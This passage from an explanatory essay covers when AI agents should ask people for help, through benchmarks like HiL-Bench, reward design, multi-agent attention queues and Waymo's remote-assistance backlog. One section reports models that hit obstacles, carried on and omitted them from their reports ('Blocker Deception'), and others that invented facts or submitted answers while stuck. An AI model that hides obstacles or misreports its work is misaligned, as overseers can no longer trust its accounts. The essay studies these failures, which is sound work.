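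Newer work also favours letting the robot request help. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) trains a model to predict when a human would step in, and the robot requests help at those moments. In a driving simulator and a grid world, without real people, the method achieved near-optimal success with fewer interventions than either human-gated or earlier robot-gated methods. In Yuan and colleagues' test with cups and bins, the robot also needed less help when it decided whether to ask than when a person watched and intervened at will.

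A request can also produce training data when the teacher corrects nothing. With *ASkDAgger*, the robot shows the teacher its planned action when it is uncertain, and it can learn from the teacher's approval as well as from a correction.

A watcher is still useful despite these results, because a robot-gated method works only as well as its estimates of novelty and risk. A robot that is confidently wrong won't request help, but someone watching can still stop it.

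### Observing first, then asking

A system can also combine observation with questions. Bıyık and colleagues' system, DemPref, first uses demonstrations to roughly estimate what the person wants. It then shows the person pairs of movements and asks which is better, focusing on what the demonstrations left unclear. It stops when another answer is no longer worth the person's time.

Bıyık and colleagues proved that collecting demonstrations before asking questions yields the most information. The robot can choose better questions after it has seen the demonstrations, but it gains nothing by delaying the demonstrations, because it can't choose what they will show. In the case of the two Sams, the assistant should read the old e-mails before it asks the manager anything.

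Choosing questions well can greatly reduce the number a system needs to ask. Poddar and colleagues built a system that works out what kind of user it has by asking the user to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as two places to put a bowl. A version that picked the most informative comparisons did as well as one that didn't, with half as many questions. The users were simulated and both versions asked questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether asking works better than observing.

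Hyk and Saisubramanian come closer to that comparison. Their system, CLIPR, starts with a short conversation about the user's preferences and turns the answers into written rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold". It then follows these rules, and the user accepts or corrects each decision. If accuracy in the latest batch of decisions falls well below the earlier average, CLIPR checks whether to ask another question. With the setting used in most of the tests, an average of 80 percent and a standard deviation of 6 points, it runs this check when accuracy is below 71 percent. It always runs the check in the first batches because it has no earlier average to compare with.

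The table shows how often each method chose what a simulated user wanted, averaged over four language models.

| Method | Evidence about the user | Kitchen requests | Tidying a house | Fetching objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personal information | None | 50% | 28% | 31% |
| TidyBot | Examples with the right answers | 75% | 36% | 31% |
| CIPHER | Corrections | 73% | 44% | 58% |
| GATE | Questions at the start | 64% | 34% | 60% |
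| CLIPR | Questions, then corrections | 83% | 48% | 67% |

Asking worked better than observing on some tasks and worse on others. GATE asked up to 15 questions but did worse on kitchen requests than TidyBot and CIPHER, which asked none. On fetching objects, GATE was correct about twice as often as TidyBot, probably because the observed choices didn't reveal the user's full preferences. The user had a complete ranking, such as Coke, then Pepsi, then Sprite, in each of ten categories, and there were only 11 examples. An example in which the user picks Coke doesn't show whether Pepsi comes before Sprite, but a single question can get the whole ranking.

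Hyk and Saisubramanian also tested three of the methods on 30 people. GATE and CLIPR could ask up to five opening questions. On kitchen scenarios like those used to learn the preferences, CLIPR was right 84 percent of the time, GATE 70 percent and CIPHER 61 percent. On new kinds of scenario, CLIPR was right 87 percent of the time, GATE 85 percent and CIPHER 81 percent. All three did better on the new scenarios, so these may have been easier. Participants said CLIPR took less effort than the other two.

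CLIPR opens with questions, so it isn't strictly a system that observes first. The researchers also tested a version that started with no rules and learned only by acting, receiving corrections and asking about its failures. On all three sets of tasks, it still did significantly better than a model with no personal information. This version suits tasks where a mistake does little harm, such as bringing someone a drink, but not tasks where a mistake can't be undone, such as sending an e-mail.

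CLIPR also uses observed behaviour to check what people tell it. It adopts a new rule only if the rule would have done at least as well as its current rules on the decisions it has made since the last update. In one test, a simulated user deliberately gave false and changing answers to its follow-up questions. CLIPR rejected 25 of the 33 resulting rule changes, and accuracy was 2 to 11 percentage points higher than without the check. The check needs reliable corrections to compare the answers with, and in this test the corrections always matched the user's true preferences.

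## Do current agents ask when they should, and can they be trained to?

In coding agents such as Claude Code, the model decides when to call the question tool. A log of its calls doesn't include the questions it should have asked but didn't. To count those, researchers need tasks in which they know exactly what information is missing.

### A benchmark with hidden gaps

In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) describe 300 such tasks that they built at the data company Scale AI. Half are changes to large software projects and half are database queries. Trained annotators added three to five gaps to each existing task, 1,131 in all. About 42 percent of the gaps are missing information, such as the time limit for "quick" in a query about the number of "quick pit stops". Another 36 percent are ambiguous requests, such as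 "countries in the Middle East", and 22 percent are contradictions, such as a request for patients who are both middle-aged and geriatric.

An agent can find most of the gaps only after it has started work, so it would miss them if it asked all its questions at the start. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the written database tasks and the question tool but no access to the databases, it found 11 percent of the gaps. With access, it found 61 percent.

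The agent can call a tool named ask_human, but a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, plays the human. It compares each question with a list of the task's gaps. If the question targets one of them, the agent gets the stored answer. Otherwise it gets the words "irrelevant question". The simulated human replies at once and never gives a wrong answer on purpose, but it's stricter than most colleagues would be. It rejects questions that are too broad and fills at most one gap per question, and in a check against human labels it recognised only 91 percent of valid questions.

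Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if models almost never solved it without the tool (at most 5 percent of the time) and at least one model usually solved it with all the answers supplied. They also excluded gaps that an experienced programmer could fill with a common default, such as three retries after a failed connection. With these checks, a failure probably comes from not asking rather than from a lack of skill. But the benchmark can't measure how often agents fail in ordinary work, where a sensible guess is often right.

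### How Ask-F1 scores the questions

Ask-F1 combines two shares. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a gap, and recall is the share of the gaps that its questions resolve. The score is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions, only four of which are relevant. Its recall is 4/5, or 80 percent, and its precision is 4/50, or 8 percent. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5 percent, whereas an ordinary average would be 44 percent. If the agent had resolved the same four gaps with five questions, it would have scored 80 percent. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number, so an agent can't score well by asking the person many irrelevant questions.

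Unlike the cost rule, Ask-F1 doesn't account for how much a failure matters. An agent that resolves all five gaps with 50 questions scores 18 percent and can finish the task. One that asks three good questions and stops scores 75 percent but can't finish. If a failed task costs 100 and a question costs 5, the second agent is the better choice, at a total cost of 115 against 250. If a failed task costs 1,000, the first is much better, at 250 against 1,015. Ask-F1 ranks the second agent higher in both cases.

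### How four models did in early 2026

According to Scale Labs' public ranking page, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the agents were told that a knowledgeable person was available and that they should use the tool for anything they couldn't resolve themselves. Few of the missed questions can therefore be due to agents not knowing they could ask. The table counts a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

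| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% | 1.0 |
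| **Software tasks** | | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% | 4.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% | 1.5 |

On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's success rate fell from 90.7 to 39.3 percent, and GPT-5.3-Codex's from 86.0 to 5.3 percent. Part of the drop occurs because a single unresolved gap is enough to fail a task. If Claude had a 61 percent chance of resolving each of four gaps, independently, it would resolve all four in about 14 percent of attempts. It would have about a 36 percent chance of doing so at least once in three attempts, close to the 39.3 percent it achieved. Better questions would therefore raise the success rate quickly. At 90 percent per gap, the agent would resolve all four in 66 percent of attempts.

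Overall, the models found fewer gaps in the software tasks. Trinh and colleagues think this is because the models have learned so much about general programming practice that they fill a gap with the usual solution without detecting it. An undefined business term in a database query is easier to detect.

### Different ways of failing to ask

Trinh and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed runs. OpenAI's two models mostly failed by acting on false beliefs. In one run, the business notes stated that a column named economic_resilience didn't exist, but GPT-5.4 used it anyway to stand for "stable economic conditions". The question tool hardly changed how these models failed, because they had rarely identified anything to ask about. A confidence threshold would probably miss such errors too.

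Claude Opus 4.6 more often recognised that it was stuck, but submitted an answer anyway. On database tasks without the question tool, this accounted for nine of its 20 "alignment" failures, which are runs where the agent pursues the wrong goal or makes something up. With the tool, it accounted for eight of 20. Both samples are small, so these proportions are uncertain. Claude also used two to five times as many tokens as any other model, often exploring at length without running the query it needed.

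Gemini 3.1 Pro asked the most questions on database tasks, and nearly two-thirds of them were irrelevant. With the tool, its tool-use failures fell from 50 runs to 17. Runs with wrong actions fell from 19 to 14, and runs in which it never took the critical step fell from 28 to three. Trinh and colleagues report that the tool changed how the model failed, with wrong actions rising from 38 to 82 percent of these failures and missed critical steps falling from 56 to 18 percent. Since both kinds of failure became less common, the effect looks more like an improvement than an exchange of one fault for another.

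The paper concludes that each family of models has a stable pattern that comes from its training rather than from the task. The evidence for this is mixed. On software tasks, the models failed in much the same ways. Across both kinds of task, GPT-5.4 resolved 25 percent of the gaps, while GPT-5.5, which appears in the paper's fuller ranking, resolved 53 percent. The reluctance to ask that seemed typical of OpenAI's models had largely gone by the later version.

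### Scores at the end of 2026

Newer models do far better. The scores below are from Scale Labs' ranking in early December 2026 and appear to be the share of all 300 tasks a model solved in at least one of three attempts. Most have a margin of error of four to six points.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.67 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.33 |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.32 |
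| Gemini 4 Argon | 62.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 39.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.67 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 4.33 |

The testing has probably changed since the paper, which gives Claude Opus 4.6 a combined score of only 24. Within the ranking, though, the best Claude model's score has doubled. The leading models now solve about as many tasks by asking as the early-2026 models did when given all the information (77 to 87 percent across the two domains).

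I would be wrong to call the problem solved on this evidence, however.

A user normally gives an agent one attempt, not three. If every task were equally hard, a 77 percent chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts would mean only a 39 percent chance on each attempt. Two hundred of the 300 tasks are public, so newer models may have trained on them or on similar ones. The success rate also doesn't measure how many questions the agent needed.

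### How often Claude Code asks in practice

Anthropic's findings on its coding agent seem more favourable than the early HiL-Bench results. In 500,000 interactive sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also paused to ask more often than users interrupted it, and its questions increased faster with complexity than their interruptions did. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some idea of when it is unsure.

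Anthropic also warns against reading too much into the numbers. Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and product features such as Plan Mode may affect how often it asks. Claude itself sorted the sessions and the reasons for each stop, and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking the underlying conversations by hand.

Many of these pauses also differ from the ones HiL-Bench tests. Only 13 percent of stops were due to a vague or incomplete request, which is the closest of the reasons given earlier to HiL-Bench's hidden gaps.

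Users most often interrupted Claude Code to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent of interruptions). In some of these cases, Claude Code probably should have asked a question. In another 17 percent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also stopped it because they had enough help to continue alone (7 percent), wanted to take the next step themselves (7 percent) or had changed their requirements (5 percent).

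The two studies are compatible because Anthropic counted the questions Claude asked, while Trinh and colleagues also knew which questions an agent should have asked. Suppose a simple task has one gap on average and a hard task has four. If an agent asks about half the gaps in simple tasks and 30 percent of those in hard ones, it asks 0.5 questions per simple task and 1.2 per hard task. It asks more than twice as often on hard tasks, but it also misses 2.8 gaps per task instead of 0.5.

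Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.7 questions per task on HiL-Bench's software tasks, more than any other model in the main comparison, but only about a quarter were relevant, and it resolved about a third of the gaps. Judged only by the number of questions, it would have seemed quite willing to ask.

Fewer calls on people can also be a good sign. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. A help rate is hard to interpret without also measuring the results.

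### Obstacles the agent leaves out of its report

An agent can also run into an obstacle, carry on without asking and then fail to mention it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models did this more often than GPT-6 Astra, for example when a file was missing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that the models otherwise performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem in a section called "Blocker Deception".

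Suppose the office assistant can't open the new quarterly report, attaches last quarter's instead and tells the manager that it has sent the report to Patel. The manager has no question to answer and no reason to interrupt, so the session would look problem-free in counts like Anthropic's.

Better estimates of uncertainty wouldn't necessarily make agents report obstacles. GPT-5.4 invented a use for a column that didn't exist because it had failed to detect that the column was missing, but an agent that gets a "file not found" message has already detected the problem and needs a habit of reporting it. OpenAI substantially reduced such omissions in its coding agent, Codex, by adding instructions, which suggests that the models can report obstacles when told to. Developers who use the same models in other products may have to write such instructions themselves.

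### What different rewards teach an agent

Training can change a model's habits rather than work around them, as instructions do. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts many tasks, software scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Whether the agent learns to ask depends on what the score includes.

Suppose the assistant gets a reward of 1 for sending the report to the right Sam and 0 for sending it to the wrong one. If it is 70 percent sure that Sam Patel is the right one, guessing earns 0.7 on average and asking a reliable manager earns 1, so it learns to ask. With no penalty for questions, it learns to ask whenever it has any doubt, even when it is 99 percent sure, because 1 is more than 0.99. If each question subtracts 0.05 from the reward, asking earns 0.95, and the assistant learns to ask only when it is less than 95 percent sure. This is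 the threshold that the cost rule gives for an error 20 times as bad as a question.

Now suppose that every request in training gives Sam's full name. The assistant can earn 1 without asking, so a question never improves its score and may lower it if the number of steps is limited. When it later gets a request with two possible Sams, it has had no practice in asking and will tend to pick one. The same thing happens if the training requests are incomplete but nobody answers questions, because the assistant can then do no better than the 0.7 it earns by guessing.

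Trinh and colleagues argue that standard benchmarks encourage agents to guess instead of asking. These benchmarks usually supply complete instructions and score only the result, so an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement gets the same mark as one that asked. The overconfidence of reasoning models, described earlier, has a similar cause.

### Training a model on HiL-Bench

Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to ask better questions. Ask-F1 gives only one score at the end of a task, which makes it hard to learn from, so they split it into smaller rewards. The model earned 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each one that was irrelevant or repeated. At the end, it also earned a reward equal to the fraction of gaps it had found. In a task with four gaps, asking one good question about each gap would earn 4 × 0.3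 + 1 = 2.2, and asking no questions would earn 0.

This reward is generous to doubtful questions. With four gaps, finding a new one is worth 0.3 plus a quarter of the final reward, or 0.55 in total. If a question has a probability p of finding a new gap, it pays to ask when

0.55p > 0.1(1 − p)

which means whenever p is above about 15 percent. The model can therefore gain from a question that is more likely than not to waste the person's time. Trinh and colleagues made the reward larger than the penalty on purpose, to encourage the model to explore.

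They trained one version on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, then tested each on 30 new tasks of both kinds. Precision and recall both improved, and the models solved more tasks, although the reward didn't depend on solving them. That supports the view that missing information had held the model back. Each version also improved on the kind of task it hadn't trained on, though by less.

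Scale AI calls this transfer its most important finding, and concludes that the model learned to detect uncertainty it can't resolve, rather than habits specific to databases or software. But the model may instead have learned only that there is always something to ask about and that narrow questions get answers, because both kinds of task use the same question tool and simulated person, and always have at least three gaps. Testing the model on some tasks with nothing missing would help to separate the two explanations. Matsnev did this by leaving half of the requests complete. There were also only 30 test tasks of each kind, so a single task changes the success rate by more than three percentage points.

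### Learning to ask, but asking too much

*ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent to ask about personal preferences. The benchmark has eight breakfast tasks, such as making toast and coffee, in a simulated home described in text. Each of 16 simulated users has about 14 preferences, such as non-dairy milk or cereal in the bowl before the milk. Five or six apply to a typical task. The agent's score is the share of applicable preferences it satisfies. If it never makes the coffee, it fails every preference about coffee.

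The training method Reflection-DPO uses a "teacher" model that is given the user's preferences and a "student" model that isn't. The student works through a task, and at each step the teacher proposes an action. If the teacher would add almonds to the cereal and the student doesn't, the software prompts the student to write a question that might have led it to the teacher's choice, such as one about toppings.

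The software then measures how much adding the question to the conversation raises the probability the student assigns to the teacher's action. This resembles the information-gain reward described earlier, but it measures the effect on the next action instead of on the user's whole goal. If the increase is large enough, the student learns to ask the question at that step. Otherwise, it learns the teacher's action, unless it assigns that action such a low probability that some information must still be missing, in which case the software discards the example. When the student already assigns the teacher's action a higher probability than its own, no question is necessary and it learns the teacher's action.

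The last stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the model answer more probable and the student's original action less probable. About 37 percent of the training examples taught the student to ask a question. The table gives the results for users who played no part in the training. All the agents used Llama 3.1 70B.

| Agent | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
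| Untrained, free to ask | 34.3% | 2.3 |
| Untrained, reasons before each action | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Trained on its own best attempts | 33.5% | 2.0 |
| Reflection-DPO | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Asks before every action | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| Teacher, knows the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

Reflection-DPO satisfied more preferences than any other agent that could choose when to ask. It also asked more when more preferences applied, while the untrained agents asked about the same number of questions whatever the task. But it asked the user nearly ten questions to make breakfast, four or five more than the number of relevant preferences. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the agent asks more than it needs to because their method doesn't penalise questions.

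The extra questions helped only a little. Compared with the untrained agent, Reflection-DPO asked 7.2 more questions per task and satisfied 8.6 percent more of about 5.5 preferences, or roughly half a preference. That is about 15 questions for each additional preference satisfied. The agent that asked before every action needed about 30 further questions for each additional preference. If ignoring a preference is 20 times as bad as asking a question, Reflection-DPO's extra questions are just worth asking, but those of the agent that always asks are not. For most people, that ratio is probably too high for a preference as minor as which milk they get.

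Many questions from the agent that always asked were also about things it could have checked itself, such as whether the stove was on medium heat. Even the teacher, which knew every preference, satisfied only about two-thirds of them, because it sometimes forgot steps such as buttering the toast, an error that asking more questions would not fix.

One variant in the same study shows how training can teach an agent to guess. Patel and colleagues left out the question-writing step and trained the student only on the teacher's actions. The teacher never had to ask, because it already knew the answers, so the student learned to act as if it knew them too. It asked about one question per task and satisfied only 16.5 percent of preferences, well below the untrained agent that never asked.

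Patel and colleagues suggest penalizing the agent for asking questions and letting it learn from earlier sessions with the same user. In a home, memory may help more than the penalty, because someone who wants oat milk on Monday will probably want it on Tuesday. A user may accept answering ten questions once but would find it a nuisance every morning.

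## What happens when many agents call on one person?

A threshold that suits one agent can fail when several agents share the same person, because each question has to wait for the ones ahead of it. Suppose ten assistants each ask the same manager a question at the same moment, and each answer takes three minutes. The first assistant waits three minutes and the last waits thirty. Their waits add up to 165 minutes, compared with 30 if each assistant had its own manager.

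The cost rule for a single agent doesn't include this delay. With the earlier costs of 100 for an error and 5 for a question, its threshold is 95 percent if the manager is always right. If nine other assistants are waiting and it costs 1 to delay each of them, the total cost of the question is 14, and the threshold drops to 86 percent. It rises again as the queue clears, so the right threshold changes during the day.

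Anthropic's staff already have this problem. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August interactive AI agents were working six times as many hours as employees, and they call human attention the bottleneck. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent 80 percent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. That figure doesn't measure how much the company lost, because an idle agent does little harm if nobody needs its work yet. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

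The agents are also bad at signalling which requests matter. Hochstein quotes an engineer imitating one: "I need my juice box opened and it's an emergency". An agent with a serious problem sounds no more urgent. One response among the staff was an agent that triages the other agents' requests.

### Searching, working or asking

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of several agents that call on the same person. Each agent has a task with one missing fact, such as the longest delivery time a manager will accept from a supplier. The agent may also have work it can do without that fact, such as adding up each supplier's costs.

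In each time period, an agent can search the records once, do one unit of its other work, or wait. It can also send the person a question, which stays open while the agent carries on. The person is available in only some periods and answers at most one question in each. If a search finds the fact first, the agent withdraws its question. Every search, question and answer adds a penalty, and so does every period in which a task remains unfinished. A central controller makes all the agents' decisions to minimize the expected total penalty.

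Let p be the chance that the records contain the fact, and α the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / [1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ]

If p is 0.6 and α is 0.5, the first search has a 0.30 chance of success. After one failure, the next search has a 0.15/0.70, or 0.21, chance, and after two it has a 0.075/0.55, or 0.14, chance. The chance falls because each failure makes it more likely that nobody recorded the fact. After two failures, the probability that the fact is in the records has dropped from 60 to 27 percent.

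### When a single agent should ask

Wang and colleagues first consider one agent that has finished all its other work. They prove that it only has to count its failed searches and compare the count with two thresholds. At one threshold it sends its question. At the other it stops searching while the question is open. Searching during the wait is worthwhile as long as

q(k) × (η + w/a) > c

where η is the cost of an answer, w the cost of one period's delay, a the chance that the person is available in a given period, and c the cost of a search. The part in brackets is what a successful search saves, namely the answer itself and an average wait of 1/a periods.

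Suppose an answer and a period's delay each cost 1, a search costs 0.1, and the person is available half the time. A successful search then saves 3, so the agent should keep searching until the chance of success drops to about 3 percent. With the values of p and α above, the chance drops to that level after five failed searches.

When the agent should send the question depends on how much the notification itself disturbs the person. If the disturbance is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once and keep searching while it waits. At 3 it should ask after one failed search, at 8 after three, and at 60 after six, which is one more than it would make with a question already open.

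### Why other work can favour asking early

In the model, an agent with other work to do can have more reason to ask the person. A search takes time that the agent could spend on that work, but the person can answer while the agent is working.

In one example, the records have a 50 percent chance of containing the fact, and a single search settles whether they do. An agent with nothing else to do should search first and ask only if the search fails, so the person has to answer half the time. An agent with one unit of other work to do should ask immediately. If the person is available, the answer arrives while the agent works. If not, the agent searches and withdraws the question if it finds the fact. In this case, the person has to answer 75 percent of the time.

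With the costs in this example, the extra work changes the agent's first move only when p is between 0.42 and 0.525. It affects the person more broadly. When agents could search repeatedly, one more unit of work raised the expected number of answers in at least 88 percent of the settings that Wang and colleagues examined.

Letting agents withdraw questions can have a similar effect. In the same example, an agent that can't withdraw a question should search before asking. Allowing withdrawal lowers the expected total cost from 3.60 to 3.55, but raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50 to 75 percent. A company that compared the two designs only by help rate would choose the one with the higher expected cost.

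### Why ranking the questions one by one fails

Wang and colleagues prove that no way of scoring each question by its own task alone, such as by urgency, always puts the right question at the front of the person's queue. In their example, which has three tasks, the person is always available and one search settles whether the records contain the fact.

| Task | Cost of each period's delay | Chance that the records contain the fact |
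|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

With only A and B in the queue, the person should answer A first. The expected total cost is then 6.100, compared with 6.135 if the person answered B first. B searches in the meantime and will probably fail, but making B wait one more period adds little to the total cost.

When C joins the queue, the person should answer B first, although nothing about A or B has changed. Answering B first has a cost of 7.360, compared with 7.650 for answering A first. Answering A first would probably leave both B and C waiting. If the person answers B while A searches, A will probably find its own answer, and the person can go straight to C.

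The wrong choice is less than 1 percent worse in the first case and about 4 percent worse in the second, so a simple score may be good enough for a short queue. Wang and colleagues found that approximate scores can be useful. But a triage agent like the one at Anthropic would do better if it looked at the whole queue instead of grading each request as it came in.

### Putting a price on shared attention

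The exact best plan quickly becomes impractical to compute, because every added task multiplies the number of possible situations. Wang and colleagues therefore propose an approximation, the Pairwise Coordination Policy, which solves only problems with one or two tasks. If Vᵢ is the lowest expected cost of task i with a person to itself, and Vᵢⱼ is the lowest expected cost of tasks i and j when they share a person, then the price of sharing is

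Δᵢⱼ = Vᵢⱼ − Vᵢ − Vⱼ

Suppose two agents have no other work and only the person can help them. Each period of delay adds a penalty of 4 for one task and 1 for the other, and the person is available half the time. The task with the lower penalty waits an average of two extra periods for the other one, so the pair adds an extra penalty of 2. To estimate the future penalty for a whole queue, the policy adds up the penalty for each task alone and the extra penalty for every pair. In each period it chooses the plan with the lowest immediate penalty plus estimated future penalty.

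Wang and colleagues tested the policy on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, small enough for them to compute the true optimum.

| Policy | Average cost above the optimum | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise policy | 0.07% | 1.87% |
| Same method, without the prices for sharing | 1.24% | 21.0% |
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 30.9% | 236.2% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138.3% |
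| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 330.9% |

The pairwise policy cost 18 to 31 percent less, on average, than the three simple rules at the bottom of the table. Most of that saving comes from properly weighing a search against asking the person for each task. The prices for sharing add very little, because the version without them was already within 1.24 percent of the optimum.

The prices saved more when the queue was longer, 2.3 percent with four tasks and 12.1 percent with 48. They mainly lead agents to search more and ask the person less, because a successful search also leaves the person free to help the other agents.

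In a further test, agents running on OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol chose suppliers for four purchases at a time. With expensive searches and the person available in a quarter of the periods, the average cost was 40.3 with the pairwise policy and 46.6 without the prices. When searches were just as expensive but the person was always available, the pairwise policy did no better than always asking. Each setting had only ten sets of purchases, and the savings varied widely between them.

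The "person" in this test was a script that returned the right answer. The model also assumes that every answer is correct, even from someone tired or rushed, and that every successful search finds the right fact. Its agents never act on a guess, so the model can't show whether an assistant that is 90 percent sure should go ahead when the queue is long. Real people tend to answer several questions in one sitting and then disappear for a while, which the model leaves out.

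The controller also needs good estimates of p, α and the person's availability. When Wang and colleagues made it underestimate availability by 0.2, the pairwise policy's average cost was 0.74 percent above the optimum, slightly worse than the version without prices, which was 0.53 percent above.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also acknowledges that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and that the slow replies added to congestion in some places. Waymo eventually paused its service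 in the area.

The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, describes more serious problems in its summary of a March 2026 hearing. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation. The backlog can't account for every stalled car, since traffic was gridlocked anyway. But Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from the cars had also slowed its answers on the hotline for emergency crews, whose questions were more urgent.

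The harm from a queue depends partly on what a vehicle does while it waits. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that if nobody answers one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Such a manoeuvre may be harder on a city street full of stationary traffic.

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The assistants answer requests but don't monitor the cars. If staffing was similar in December and all 1,500 stalled cars had asked for help at once, each assistant would have had about 21 requests. Even if each request took only 30 seconds, the last car would have waited more than ten minutes.

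The same staffing can work on an ordinary day because the cars run into trouble at different times and rarely end up needing the answer. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo wrote that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests themselves before an assistant replies. Agents in Wang and colleagues' model similarly withdraw questions. In the power cut, however, a single cause made many cars unsure at once. The model leaves out that kind of surge because it treats the outcomes of different agents' searches as independent. A company that planned its staffing from average demand could also overlook such surges.

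Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment and was now adjusting them to its current scale. Its main change was to send the whole fleet information about regional power cuts, so that cars can cross dark junctions more decisively. One update can then replace thousands of separate requests for confirmation. The change also leaves more decisions to the cars, so it is an improvement only if they handle dark signals well. At the hearing, Waymo said it had also given hotline staff more training and created a triage system for operational problems.

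Outsiders can't easily tell how close such companies are to another overload. Axios reported in *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) that seven of them answered Markey's questions about remote assistance, but none disclosed how often its staff step in.

### How many requests one person can handle

Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, tested 23 people from outside the industry on guiding simulated vehicles through roadworks. Between one and four requests for help arrived at the same moment, and the participant had two minutes to deal with all of them. People could handle several requests at once, but they performed worse. The researchers stopped at four because pilot tests had shown that four was already very demanding.

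The form of the request affected how many requests participants resolved. They chose among paths the system offered in one version, placed points on the road in another, and drew the path with the mouse in a third. At the normal zoom level, guiding one vehicle took at least three inputs with offered paths, seven with points and ten by drawing. Participants preferred the offered paths, and they resolved the fewest requests by drawing. A company may therefore be able to shorten a queue without hiring anyone by having its agents offer answers to choose from, as the robot planner KnowNo does.

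Switching between vehicles also takes effort, because the operator has to work out what is happening around each new one. Wang and colleagues leave this out of their model, which gives every answer the same length. *FleetAgent* (2026) describes a system that rates how urgently each vehicle needs attention and writes a short explanation for the operator. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) divides the job between a fleet manager, who watches all the vehicles and passes on problems, and remote operators, who each help one vehicle at a time. It separates the roles on the grounds that understanding one vehicle's situation takes too much attention for the same person to oversee the rest.

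Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 software developers at their own research organisation who run several coding agents. Eight of them typically had three sessions open at once. Requests for clarification were among the signals the developers most often missed, and they would return to a session to find that the agent had been stuck on a question for some time. An agent may therefore wait much longer than the person needs to deal with the questions ahead of it, because the person doesn't know it has asked.

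Long and colleagues built a tool that plans which tasks can run side by side, keeps a log of each session and shows all the agents on one dashboard. When an agent needs an answer, its card turns yellow, blinks and displays the question. Sixteen developers did short coding tasks with and without the tool. With it, they completed tasks at a 63 percent higher rate and supervised one more agent at their busiest. The study tested the tool's features together, so some of the gain may come from the planning rather than from faster answers. The developers reported less effort in keeping track of the agents, but no significant improvement in their sense of control or their ability to redirect an agent that was going wrong.

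## Is a person who is only called on request still in charge?

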